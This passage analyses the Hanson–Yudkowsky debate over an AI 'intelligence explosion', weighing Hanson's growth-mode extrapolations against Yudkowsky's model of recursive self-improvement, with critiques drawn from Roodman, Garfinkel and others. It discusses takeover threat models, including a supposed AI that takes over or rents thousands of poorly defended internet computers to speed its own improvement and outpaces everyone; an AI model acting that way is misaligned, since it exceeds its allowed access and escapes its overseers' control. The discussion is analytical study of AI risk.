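To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one did. When hunting took over from the growth of animal brains, the doubling time halved 7.3 times, falling by a factor of about 158. A speedup of that size would cut the industrial doubling time from 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, to 2.1 weeks. Using the speedup from hunting to farming instead gives 1.3 weeks, and using the one from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

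The date is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996, respectively. If it lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition comes in 2072. Hanson also tried counting only the doublings after industry becomes dominant in 2020. Sixteen doublings of 6.3 years then give 2120, while the counts for farming and hunting give 2067 and 2075.

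In his example, people first notice the new mode in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than the year before (say, 5.3% instead of 5%). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

The forecast changed as Hanson revised the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list announcement of the first draft, gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicted that growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, so that an economy then doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month. These numbers are inconsistent, because 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. A range of a week to a month follows only from the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years, a growth rate the economy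 had not reached.

The article also argues that the next transition could come from machines able to do most human work. Improving one part of a large system usually improves the whole only a little, so even advanced nanotechnology would only make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing made up less than a tenth of American output. Wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most workers would affect the whole economy at once. Firms could make these machines faster than families can raise workers, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of the machines would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and the larger market for computers would make them improve even faster. Hanson expected these machines to be brain emulations, but the argument applies to any machine that can do the jobs.

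This reasoning supports a large acceleration, but not a doubling time of two weeks. In Hanson's 1998 model of an economy with machine workers, as a reader quoted it under his later post *Testing My Growth Model*, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, nearly forty times slower than the forecast from the trend. Other assumptions would give different numbers, but the extra speed in his forecast comes from the historical pattern alone.

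Yudkowsky objected that Hanson forecast the same growth rate whatever the next great innovation turned out to be. Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the innovation was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought even a month was far too slow for an AI that rewrites its own code. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, an average over innovations whose separate effects he did not claim to know. That is a fair defence, but an average that includes drugs and brain emulations is of limited use for predicting what a self-improving AI would do.

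### Do first movers gain less each time?

World output totals do not show how growth is distributed. If output doubles every two weeks, the total is the same whether ten thousand firms share the growth or one machine in a basement accounts for all of it. Hanson therefore needed a second pattern to argue against foom, and he set it out in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), a day before his post on the outside view.

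The pioneers of each new growth mode have gained less than the pioneers of the one before. The first many-celled organisms probably began as a tiny lineage, and their descendants came to dominate much of life. A few thousand early humans gave rise to everyone alive today. In Europe, Africa and Bali, only 20% to 50% of the later population descended from the invading farmers, and the rest came from locals who had learned to farm in time. Western Europe started the industrial revolution, yet its share of the world's population fell from about 18% in 1500 to about 4% in 2008. Hanson estimated that Western Europeans had increased their relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

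In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three reasons why later transitions produced less inequality between pioneers and everyone else. First, a doubling time now contains fewer generations, so if pioneers keep their lead for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, they have fewer generations in which to outbreed others. Second, information spreads more easily. A factory owner can copy a rival's machines, but an animal species cannot copy a rival's better brain, which spreads only when its owners displace the others. Third, people depend on each other over larger areas. Western Europe industrialised as a unit, so Britain gained little relative to its neighbours there, while the region gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality.

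The evidence is weakest for the transition to industry, which is also the most relevant case. Hanson counted descendants, and he remarked in passing that Western Europeans had gained more in income. They had gained much more in power, and by 1900 a few of their governments ruled a large part of the world. A reader commented on the post that inequality in power was what mattered, and power is also what people fear an AI would gain. The decline in inequality does not obviously continue from farming to industry if it is measured by conquest.

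Hanson admitted that the argument from generations is sensitive to how long a generation is. At 25 years per generation, a doubling time contained about 9,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming, and less than one under industry. But software can copy itself in minutes, so a doubling time of two weeks could contain thousands of generations. Information about AI may also spread more slowly than information about earlier technologies did. One commenter noted that neighbours can see how a farm works, whereas a firm that keeps its AI on its own servers gives competitors very little to copy.

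Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality depends mostly on his assumption about how long the pioneer's lead lasts. If rivals need six months to discover and copy an innovation, because they have to hire people and build things, and the pioneer's output doubles every two weeks, the pioneer goes through thirteen doublings and grows about 8,000-fold before anyone else starts. Under industrial growth, with a doubling every 15 years, the pioneer would grow only 2% in the same six months. The forecast therefore holds only if copying speeds up about as much as growth does. That may well happen in an economy of fast machine minds that trade with each other, but Hanson's history of farmers and factory owners cannot establish it, since none of them grew that quickly.

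### How much the record can support

Hanson's three speed-ups, of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings, are a very small sample, and he also gave a chance of a quarter to a half that the series would break off. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as these three, it is equally likely to take any of the four ranks in size, so the chance that it falls within the range already seen is only one half. Multiplying this by Hanson's chance that the series continues gives a probability of about 25% to 38% for a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

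One of the three speed-ups starts from the growth of animal brains, as estimated from the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million, which implies that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Hanson included brain growth because a human economy could not begin until there was an animal with hands and a large enough brain. But brain size is not a quantity of goods, and he could have chosen another measure of life before humans with a different doubling time. Without this speed-up, only two remain, and the chance that the next one falls between them drops to one in three.

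The figures for hunters are doubtful too. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, traced Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC to a 1984 paper. That paper multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, but the product is 9.65 million, not half a million. The paper's author readily assumed there was an error when Roodman wrote to him. Roodman also noted that the figure of ten thousand for two million years ago comes from genetics and describes the breeding population we descend from, which may have been a small part of the population alive then.

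If the figure of 9.65 million is right, more people were alive in 750,000 BC than when farming began, when there were roughly 4 million, so the population did not grow steadily under hunting. If growth was steady and Hanson got the rate wrong, his forecast changes little. For instance, halving the hunting doubling time changes his estimates of 2.1 and 1.3 weeks to about 1.1 and 2.7 weeks.

Hanson tested the model by refitting it to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. Output grew 37-fold, close to the 35-fold growth predicted by the sum of four exponentials. Hanson preferred the CES version, which he used for the two-week forecast, but it predicted only 22-fold growth. It also placed the change to industry 40 years too late, though it gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.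 The 37-fold figure depends partly on an assumption by De Long, who added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. About half of that adjustment falls in the twentieth century if he spread it evenly.

Hanson also tested his model against archaeology in *Testing My Growth Model*. He wrote that it predicted a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, and ruled out the sudden change in human behaviour that many people believed had happened about 50,000 years ago. He cited new finds in his favour, such as stone spear points 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later villages.

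The finds do count against a sudden revolution. But the smooth acceleration comes from an added assumption that the farming transition was as gradual as the industrial one, not from the fit in his paper. In that fit, the exponent of 2.4 makes the change to farming sharp, and growth stays close to the hunting rate until about 8000 BC. Gradual change over 100,000 years would also be consistent with the continual acceleration that Hanson had rejected.

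### The growth that has not arrived

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6% a year, and the world economy has never grown that fast. By Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or 3.7% growth a year.

The programmer Hal Finney raised this problem on a mailing list in March 2000, asking whether industry could really sustain a 6.3-year doubling time and whether 15 years was more reasonable. Hanson (2000) answered in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half of what it will be at the end. A few years later, he wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the economy was still slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

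That answer can be checked, because the CES formula gives a growth rate for every year. With an exponent of 0.094, the change to industry takes more than four centuries, and growth between 2000 and 2019 should have averaged about 5.4% a year, enough to double output in 13 years. Output actually took 19 years to double. De Long's allowance for better goods adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of Hanson's series, and adjusting for this leaves a gap of about one percentage point. In the model, growth also rises throughout the century, whereas Roodman thought the ordinary expectation was that it would settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

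This error in the model's account of the present weakens the two-week forecast, but the predicted speed-up is still dramatic. If the true doubling time of the industrial mode is 19 years, the change from farming to industry was a 48-fold speed-up, and the same three calculations give a next doubling time of four weeks, six and a half weeks or about five months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes a later statement by Hanson, who expected a transition lasting roughly a decade some time in the next few centuries, followed by a doubling every few months or faster.

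### Other curves through the same history

Roodman fitted the main alternative, in which growth depends on the size of the economy. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his equation is

growth rate = s · Y^B

If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is greater than 0, a larger economy grows faster. Economists explain this by saying that more people have more ideas and everyone can use an idea at once. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, was 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time, and output becomes infinite. The median date for this was 2047.

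Roodman took the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. He did not expect infinite output. He handled chance more carefully than his predecessors by letting a shock in one year affect growth in all later years. Even with large changes to the ancient figures, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

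The economic record may not support either curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of the ancient figures and found most of the figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC comes from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the industrial revolution continued a long acceleration, and thought a single jump fitted at least as well. A single jump favours Hanson's separate modes over a smooth curve, but the unreliable figures remove much of the evidence for his doubling times.

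In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continual acceleration. He argued that a series of three exponentials needs more adjustable parameters and fits the period since 1500 terribly, even though the data are best there. He suspected that people take separate modes seriously mainly because they grew up with stories of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. The complaint about fit applies less to Hanson's CES version, which spreads the last transition over centuries, but that spread also makes the model overestimate today's growth.

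In the same discussion, under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman conceded that growth may well come in episodes. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He also explained why a small average error proves little. Any curve fits any history if the modeller attributes the differences to chance, so the modeller has to specify what chance differences should look like and check that the actual ones match. Hanson's paper has no such check, but it mentions that the largest errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors therefore resemble each other, which is a typical sign that a model has left something out. Roodman added that Hanson's pattern, if it kept repeating, would also lead to infinity, because each mode is so much shorter than the last.

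Both camps assume that growth within an era is at least exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, disputes this for productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. He found that productivity rises by equal steps, so its percentage growth slowly falls. The size of the steps changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. If they are right, the industrial era has no constant growth rate for the next mode to multiply.

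Philippon's breaks suggest another reference class. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, he put the chance of a break at roughly 0.5% to 1% a year, or about a 40% to 63% chance of at least one in a century. But these breaks probably reflect technologies like railways and electricity, and they give no reason to expect a hundredfold acceleration.

### The rule behind the extrapolation

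*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects, much as Yudkowsky does, that a forecaster has to reason about causes to know whether a trend applies. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. The explosion would change the world economy within minutes, far faster than any earlier economic transition, but nobody would count this as evidence about whether humanity survives. We would first work out the effects of the blast, and would consult the history of growth only if those effects turned out to be mainly economic.

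In the comments, Hanson replied that his critic called his use of historical rates arbitrary but had "no other basis for estimating such rates", only an appeal to uncertainty. He added that the doomsday scenario needed several further assumptions, each unlikely at the outset. He had a point about the rates, because someone who predicts a rise to overwhelming power within weeks is also forecasting a rate and needs a reason to expect weeks instead of decades.

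Some causal arguments do not rely on the poor data about ancient hunters. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report summary from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains that in standard growth models, growth typically becomes explosive when machines can replace workers, because more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. This supports Hanson's claim that growth could speed up enormously, but it concerns the economy as a whole and does not imply that a single project would gain an advantage.

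The critic replied to Hanson that some fairly simple AI designs can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. This is the kind of reason Hanson had demanded, but it doesn't include a rate either, and how strong it is depends on whether such designs exist and how hard they are to find.

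## Yudkowsky's model of optimization, from first life to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky wanted to compare the problem-solving effort that goes into a process with the improvement that comes out, because he expected a self-improving AI to feed its improvements back into the effort. He thought that Hanson, whose curves show how output grows over time, had drawn the wrong graph. Yudkowsky described his model in June 2008, in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", and developed it in a series of posts that November and December.

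### Small targets in large spaces

Yudkowsky used "optimization" to mean hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. In his example, randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce another car, or even a cart. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements would carry a passenger as well as the original, so whatever produced the car did far better than chance.

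Yudkowsky measured optimization in bits, based on the share of possibilities that are at least as good as the one the process found. Each time that share halves, the result gains one bit. A design that one random try in a thousand would match has about ten bits, and a design with forty bits would turn up about once in a trillion tries. He would not expect chance to produce a thousand bits anywhere in the universe.

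In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls having three examples to generalise from: human intelligence, natural selection and a plot device he had invented for a story. Each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Many AI researchers define intelligence by goals or by solving problems, but only a mind has goals, and natural selection produces eyes and wings without a mind.

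Yudkowsky then distinguished what he called the object level, the things being improved, from the meta level, the process that improves them. Before humans, the object level was organisms such as cats and butterflies. The meta level was natural selection, the cycle in which organisms mutate, reproduce and survive or die. A cat is far more complicated than that cycle but has almost no influence on how the cycle works.

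### The first replicator

Yudkowsky wrote in "The First World Takeover" that the universe contained no optimization before life began. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass the trait on to later stars. How common something was depended only on how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted.

The first molecule that copied itself changed this. If it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies, the chance of coming across one rose to 10⁻²⁰. Yudkowsky thought the copying mistakes mattered much more than the number of copies. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common and produced mistakes of their own. Each improvement could therefore build on earlier ones, whereas every star had started from scratch.

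He used a thought experiment to show that the search matters more than the amount of living matter. In it, someone replaces several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The drop in biomass would look like a disaster on a graph, but life has skipped billions of years of evolution and will soon grow back.

Hanson replied that he saw nothing important to disagree with in this history, although he suspected that life began before the Earth did. Yudkowsky needed an example of change that was both local and fast, but the first replicator supports only the local part. Everything alive descends from it, and there was nothing around it to trade with. The change that followed was very slow, since by the dates Hanson used, more than three billion years passed between the first cells and the first many-celled animals.

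### Brains, and the part that stays the same

For most of their history, animal brains added little to this search. A cat learns during its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure. Human brains can design almost anything, and through language and writing each generation can add to the designs of the last. Yudkowsky noted that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

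In "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen intelligence. The Believer predicts that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in only ten years. The Skeptic finds this ridiculous because nothing like it has ever happened. He also objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with the new hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas and join the boom. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth.

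Hanson thought chimpanzees fell behind because one species cannot copy another's better brain. People do copy each other's innovations, and he asked what would stop AIs from doing the same. Yudkowsky answered that the important innovations would be better versions of the brain's algorithms, which a human cannot install. This explains why people would fall behind, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about other AIs, which might be able to install the better algorithms.

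Yudkowsky was unsure why a few million years of evolution had made such a difference. He guessed that "we fell up the stairs" in a cascade where each change made the next more likely. Better models of other individuals may have led to better models of oneself, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness. On this account, chimpanzees never took the first step.

The model's main claim is that the products of optimization have rarely changed the process that made them. Organisms evolved enormously but very rarely altered natural selection itself. Yudkowsky counted cells, DNA and sex as the exceptions, and thought a good programmer would come up with ideas like these in the first ten minutes. Human inventions have likewise left the brain as it was; the inventor of Bayes's theorem, for example, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it.

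Progress could still speed up under these conditions. Yudkowsky compared it to someone jumping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near even better ones. The jumper reaches better islands faster and faster, even though their ability to jump stays the same.

### What happens when the legs improve

An AI that can rewrite its own thinking algorithms no longer has a fixed optimizer in the background. Yudkowsky explained the difference in "Sustained Strong Recursion" with a story about savings. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he believes he has discovered compound interest. But he spends the $500, so his cumulative earnings still rise in a straight line, now by $100,500 a year. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his holding would grow by 4% a year and pass $700,000 after fifty years.

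In symbols, the straight line is y = mt, where y is the amount, t is time and m is a constant. With reinvestment, the rate of growth depends on the amount so far:

dy/dt = my

The solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not think that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI with an equation like this. But a slightly more general one, which is only an illustration and not his own model, helps to show what his argument requires:

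dy/dt = y^p

Here y is the AI's ability, and p is how strongly that ability speeds up further improvement. If y starts at 1, the results are:

| p | Ability at time t | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 99 | 9,999 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 18 | 198 |
| 1 | e^t | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

When p is below 1, ability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each period. When p is 1, the percentage is constant. When p is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date, as output does in Roodman's equation.

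Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", but the equation alone does not imply this. For example, if p is one half and time is measured in years, the AI takes 18 years to become a hundred times as capable, which is neither flat nor explosive.

In Yudkowsky's model, natural selection worked at a roughly constant rate and improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Brains that stayed the same then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or faster. In a self-improving AI, that knowledge and technology would improve the mind that produces them. Yudkowsky argued that this loop would greatly amplify any excess or shortfall in returns, so the AI would improve gradually only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

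Yudkowsky used "flat" to mean flat on a human timescale. He would count an AI as stalled if it needed fifty years to carry out the changes it had already planned. It might then take over thousands of poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent them, and start to improve quickly. So he was claiming that an AI could improve itself at almost any pace, and that this pace was unlikely to fall in the narrow range people would find comfortable.

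That would be persuasive if the AI were improving alone. But Yudkowsky agreed that human programmers would have to improve an early AI, because it would be too weak to improve itself. Progress therefore starts at a human pace and speeds up only as the AI takes over more of the work. If it takes over one task at a time, the speedup could take years without any fine tuning.

### The atomic pile

The best-known comparison in these posts is with the first nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team tested the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, under the stands of a Chicago sports field. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

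Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. With 57 layers in place, the team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. Each time they moved it, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After they pulled it out another twelve inches, k was 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with a k of 0.9994. When k is below 1, a chain of splits dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) splits, or about 1,700 for 0.9994, whereas a chain with k above 1 can keep growing. A tiny, continuous change in the pile had therefore completely changed the outcome, and nobody could have predicted this by extending the earlier readings.

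An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, shows what happens when k is well below 1. Suppose it optimizes its own code and becomes 20% faster. The time this saves lets it find another 4%, then another 0.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, so k is 0.2.

In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky added that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, from the decay of fission fragments. Without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as these late neutrons arrived. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. He thought an AI could be dangerous in the same way if it could benefit from its improvements at once, by editing its code or renting servers, without waiting for someone to build a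 chip factory.

He said in the report that he did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. It does show that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it differs from AI in two important ways. First, a program has to find a new improvement each time, whereas the pile repeats the same event, so the program's k may fall as it uses up the easy improvements. Second, nobody in 2008 knew how to calculate k for an AI, whereas Fermi could calculate the pile's threshold because he understood neutrons. An AI could also keep improving with k just below 1, since at 0.9 each improvement made from outside would eventually add up to ten.

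### Engineers who run on their own chips

The commenter Tim Tyler repeatedly told Yudkowsky that chip design was already recursive, since the engineers used computers. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, or received computers from ten years in the future in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time of Moore's law would change from 18 months to 19 with the old computers, or to 17 with the future ones. He had never worked at Intel and offered to stand corrected, but he took the small difference to mean that the feedback from better computers to chip design was weak.

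He then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, and that each doubling of chip speed took them 18 months as they experienced time. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the second would take nine months of ordinary time and the third four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

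The mathematics is simple. In the ordinary world, the speed of chips grows as e^t. If y is the time the engineers have experienced, the speed is e^y instead, and the speed is also the rate at which their time passes. So

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and this becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C. If research then got stuck for ten years, it would be stuck for ten years of the engineers' time. At 64 times human speed, that would be over in about eight weeks.

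Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. He had assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the engineers, and he thought faster minds were less interesting than better ones. But the scenario passes his own test, because if these engineers received chips from six doublings ahead, they would immediately progress 64 times as fast.

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky kept changing what he meant by recursion. If Yudkowsky meant a loop in which each thing helps the next to grow, Hanson objected, many such loops exist and do not speed up. If he meant accelerating growth, he still had to show that an AI would grow that way. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a change one can make to a system, from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), and not either of the things Hanson described.

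This change is justified for the chip engineers, because the speed of the chips is the rate at which their time passes. In other cases, making it can mean assuming the conclusion. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if returns were less than proportional, the recursive version would be slower than the original. But under his own rule, y = √t becomes dy/dt = √y, which has the solution y = t²/4, so a process that was slowing down now speeds up. The acceleration comes from treating a level of ability as a rate of improvement, and he and Hanson disagreed about whether an AI's ability works that way.

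### Hanson's test against history

Hanson had tried to test the model as soon as he read it. In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", he interpreted it as ranking innovations by depth. New kinds of optimizer, such as natural selection or human culture, should have increased growth the most, followed by improvements to an existing optimizer, such as sex or science, and then by ordinary inventions.

Hanson compared this ranking with the fossil record. One source listed five dramatic events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion, single-celled organisms with nuclei 1.8 billion, sexual organisms 1.1 billion, and many-celled animals 0.6 billion. He counted perhaps two of them as improvements to natural selection, and none as a new kind of optimizer. This part of the test is weak because the fossil record is poor, as Hanson admitted, and because the source lists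 events someone picked as dramatic rather than growth rates.

Human history is a better test of the model. The model seems to require that the arrival of humans sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, but in Hanson's figures the three speed-ups are about equal. He also did not think that writing explained the rise of farming, or that scientific thinking explained the rise of industry. Few people could write when farming began, and writing did little to help farmers, who had learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that the decisive change was a network of specialists, which needed a larger and denser economy.

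He concluded from this that a machine might have full power to change its own design and still lack "the wisdom to usefully make such changes", in which case gaining that power would not be very dramatic.

Yudkowsky felt overinterpreted, because he had not thought of farming at all when listing major innovations. When he did think about it, he saw it as a way to support a hundred times as many brains, and later cities, specialists and writing. Hanson then asked, if deep changes had not caused past speed-ups, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?"

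### What growth rates leave out

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in November, in "Observing Optimization", where he argued that growth rates do not measure optimization. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy, and the supply of rabbits is fixed. The new wolves replace the old ones, and the total number of wolves falls. Better weapons may likewise reduce human populations. To see whether sex had sped up evolution, Yudkowsky would look at how quickly new adaptations replaced old ones and how much genetic complexity a species could maintain, rather than count animals.

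Biologists had already had trouble measuring evolutionary progress. George Williams, whose 1966 book criticised the idea that evolution makes steady progress, pointed out that the liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog, passing through a snail and a sheep and changing form several times. It is hard to plot progress over a billion years if biologists cannot agree which of two animals is more advanced.

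In his next post, Yudkowsky explained the speed of a search by three things: how many good improvements lie nearby, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it uses them. Farming gave human thought more resources. Multicellular bodies opened a rich new range of designs. Sex changed how the search worked. He remarked that "our abstractions are already breaking down" with DNA, which seemed to do more than one of these at once. He denied that deeper changes always have larger effects. Deeper changes are rare, he argued, so ordinary innovations explain most of the historical record, and some of those were huge.

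Hanson agreed that the effect of an innovation depends on much more than its depth. But if, as this defence allows, ordinary inventions can cause enormous speed-ups and deep changes can fail to show up in the growth record, then hardly any pattern in that record could count against the model. Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he could not connect his concepts to history, "I sure hope you have some data you can connect them to."

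Yudkowsky answered, much as he had in defending the weak inside view, that answering easy questions does not require a close fit to data. His examples included whether to expect fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian period and whether the curves of optimization fall in the narrow range that would allow a slow takeoff. The first question is easy because biologists have a great deal of evidence about when mammals evolved. He and Hanson had no such evidence about the second, which was the question they disagreed on.

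Yudkowsky did offer one measurable relation. He guessed that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of the population, up to a limit, and suggested a laboratory test. A positive result would show that he could make his concepts precise, but it would be little evidence of what happens when the optimizer rewrites itself.

### Returns on thinking

By 2013, Yudkowsky had accepted part of the criticism. He still thought of intelligence as efficient optimization across many fields, but he conceded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the narrowness of a target "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". He restated the problem in terms of investment. An AI can use its thinking to find better algorithms or to get more or faster computers, which let it think better. The return on cognitive reinvestment is how much its thinking improves. The philosopher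 David Chalmers had framed the central question similarly, asking whether an increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

The report describes three possible outcomes, which depend on k, a multiplication factor borrowed from the physics of the atomic pile. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". If it is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", a gradual acceleration of the whole economy like the one Hanson expected. If k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an "explosion", in which the first AI to get sustained returns soon outpaces everyone else.

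The fizzle follows from strongly diminishing returns. On many problems in computer science, each equal step forward takes several times as much computing as the one before. If an AI puts w units of work into improving itself, it may gain only log(w). If w is a million and the logarithm is base ten, the gain is 6. When the AI adds those 6 units to its million and tries again, its gain rises by less than a hundred-thousandth. In this future, a million copies of a great mathematician would achieve only slightly more than one, and most firms would find it cheaper to hire people.

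Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which curves history rules out. This would restore much of the testability he had given up in 2008, but he left the work as an open problem. Parts of the problem already had informal answers, and the one he relied on most came from human evolution.

### The evidence from human ancestors

In 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection worked on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate and did not slow down as it approached human intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and he saw no sign that it needed a thousand times as many genes. He saw no reason why an intelligent search should run into sharply diminishing returns when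 natural selection, a blind search, had not.

Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He suggested that Yudkowsky publish the result if it was new, and warned that a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether anyone had studied the question, but thought the rough comparison was good enough for his purpose. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky called a short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but reached roughly the same conclusion after a longer analysis.

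The comparison counts against the most pessimistic view. If each step towards human intelligence had required ten times as much evolution as the last, there would not have been enough time. But it cannot show that returns were constant or rising, because nobody has a scale for measuring the intelligence gained. Brains grew fourfold, but we don't know whether people are twice or a thousand times as intelligent as chimpanzees. Much of the visible difference comes from culture, which accumulated long after the brain had reached its present size. Yudkowsky had also just told Hanson that growth in numbers or size is a poor guide to optimization, which makes it hard for him to rely on brain size.

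Yudkowsky conceded that his argument from evolution might not carry over to engineering, because intelligent design might run into diminishing returns where evolution had not. An engineer takes the easy improvements first and may then find the design too complicated to change. In reply, he cited an observation about chess by Michael Vassar, a commenter, that people seem to gain rank in proportion to the time they study, while a program that searches through moves needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. Yudkowsky thought the difference arose because people learn the patterns of the game. With ten thousand times the hardware, an AI halfway between the two might become only ten times faster at improving itself, but he still considered that quite a speed-up.

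He also asked why diminishing returns should stop an AI at or below the human level, when nothing about that level is special to a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to stop there, but returns can diminish without stopping progress. With p at one half in the equation above, an AI eventually passes every level, including the human one, without ever going foom.

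## Engelbart's laboratory and whether a small team can outrun the world

Hanson thought people had already tried something close to recursive self-improvement, with human toolmakers in place of an AI. He began the main debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, seeking investors. UberTool has chosen a set of tools that each help people improve the others, and it plans to spend millions of dollars improving them together. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main advances for its own toolmakers. When its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will expand suddenly and more or less take over the world.

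Loops like this are common. One tool helps people improve a second, the second helps with a third, and the third helps with the first. If the loop is short and each tool helps a lot, the set can improve quickly for a while. But Hanson observed that such bursts usually end soon, and counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

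Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He said he would also be suspicious if the founders talked about return on investment, because people who expected to take over the world would not act like that.

### Tools for building tools

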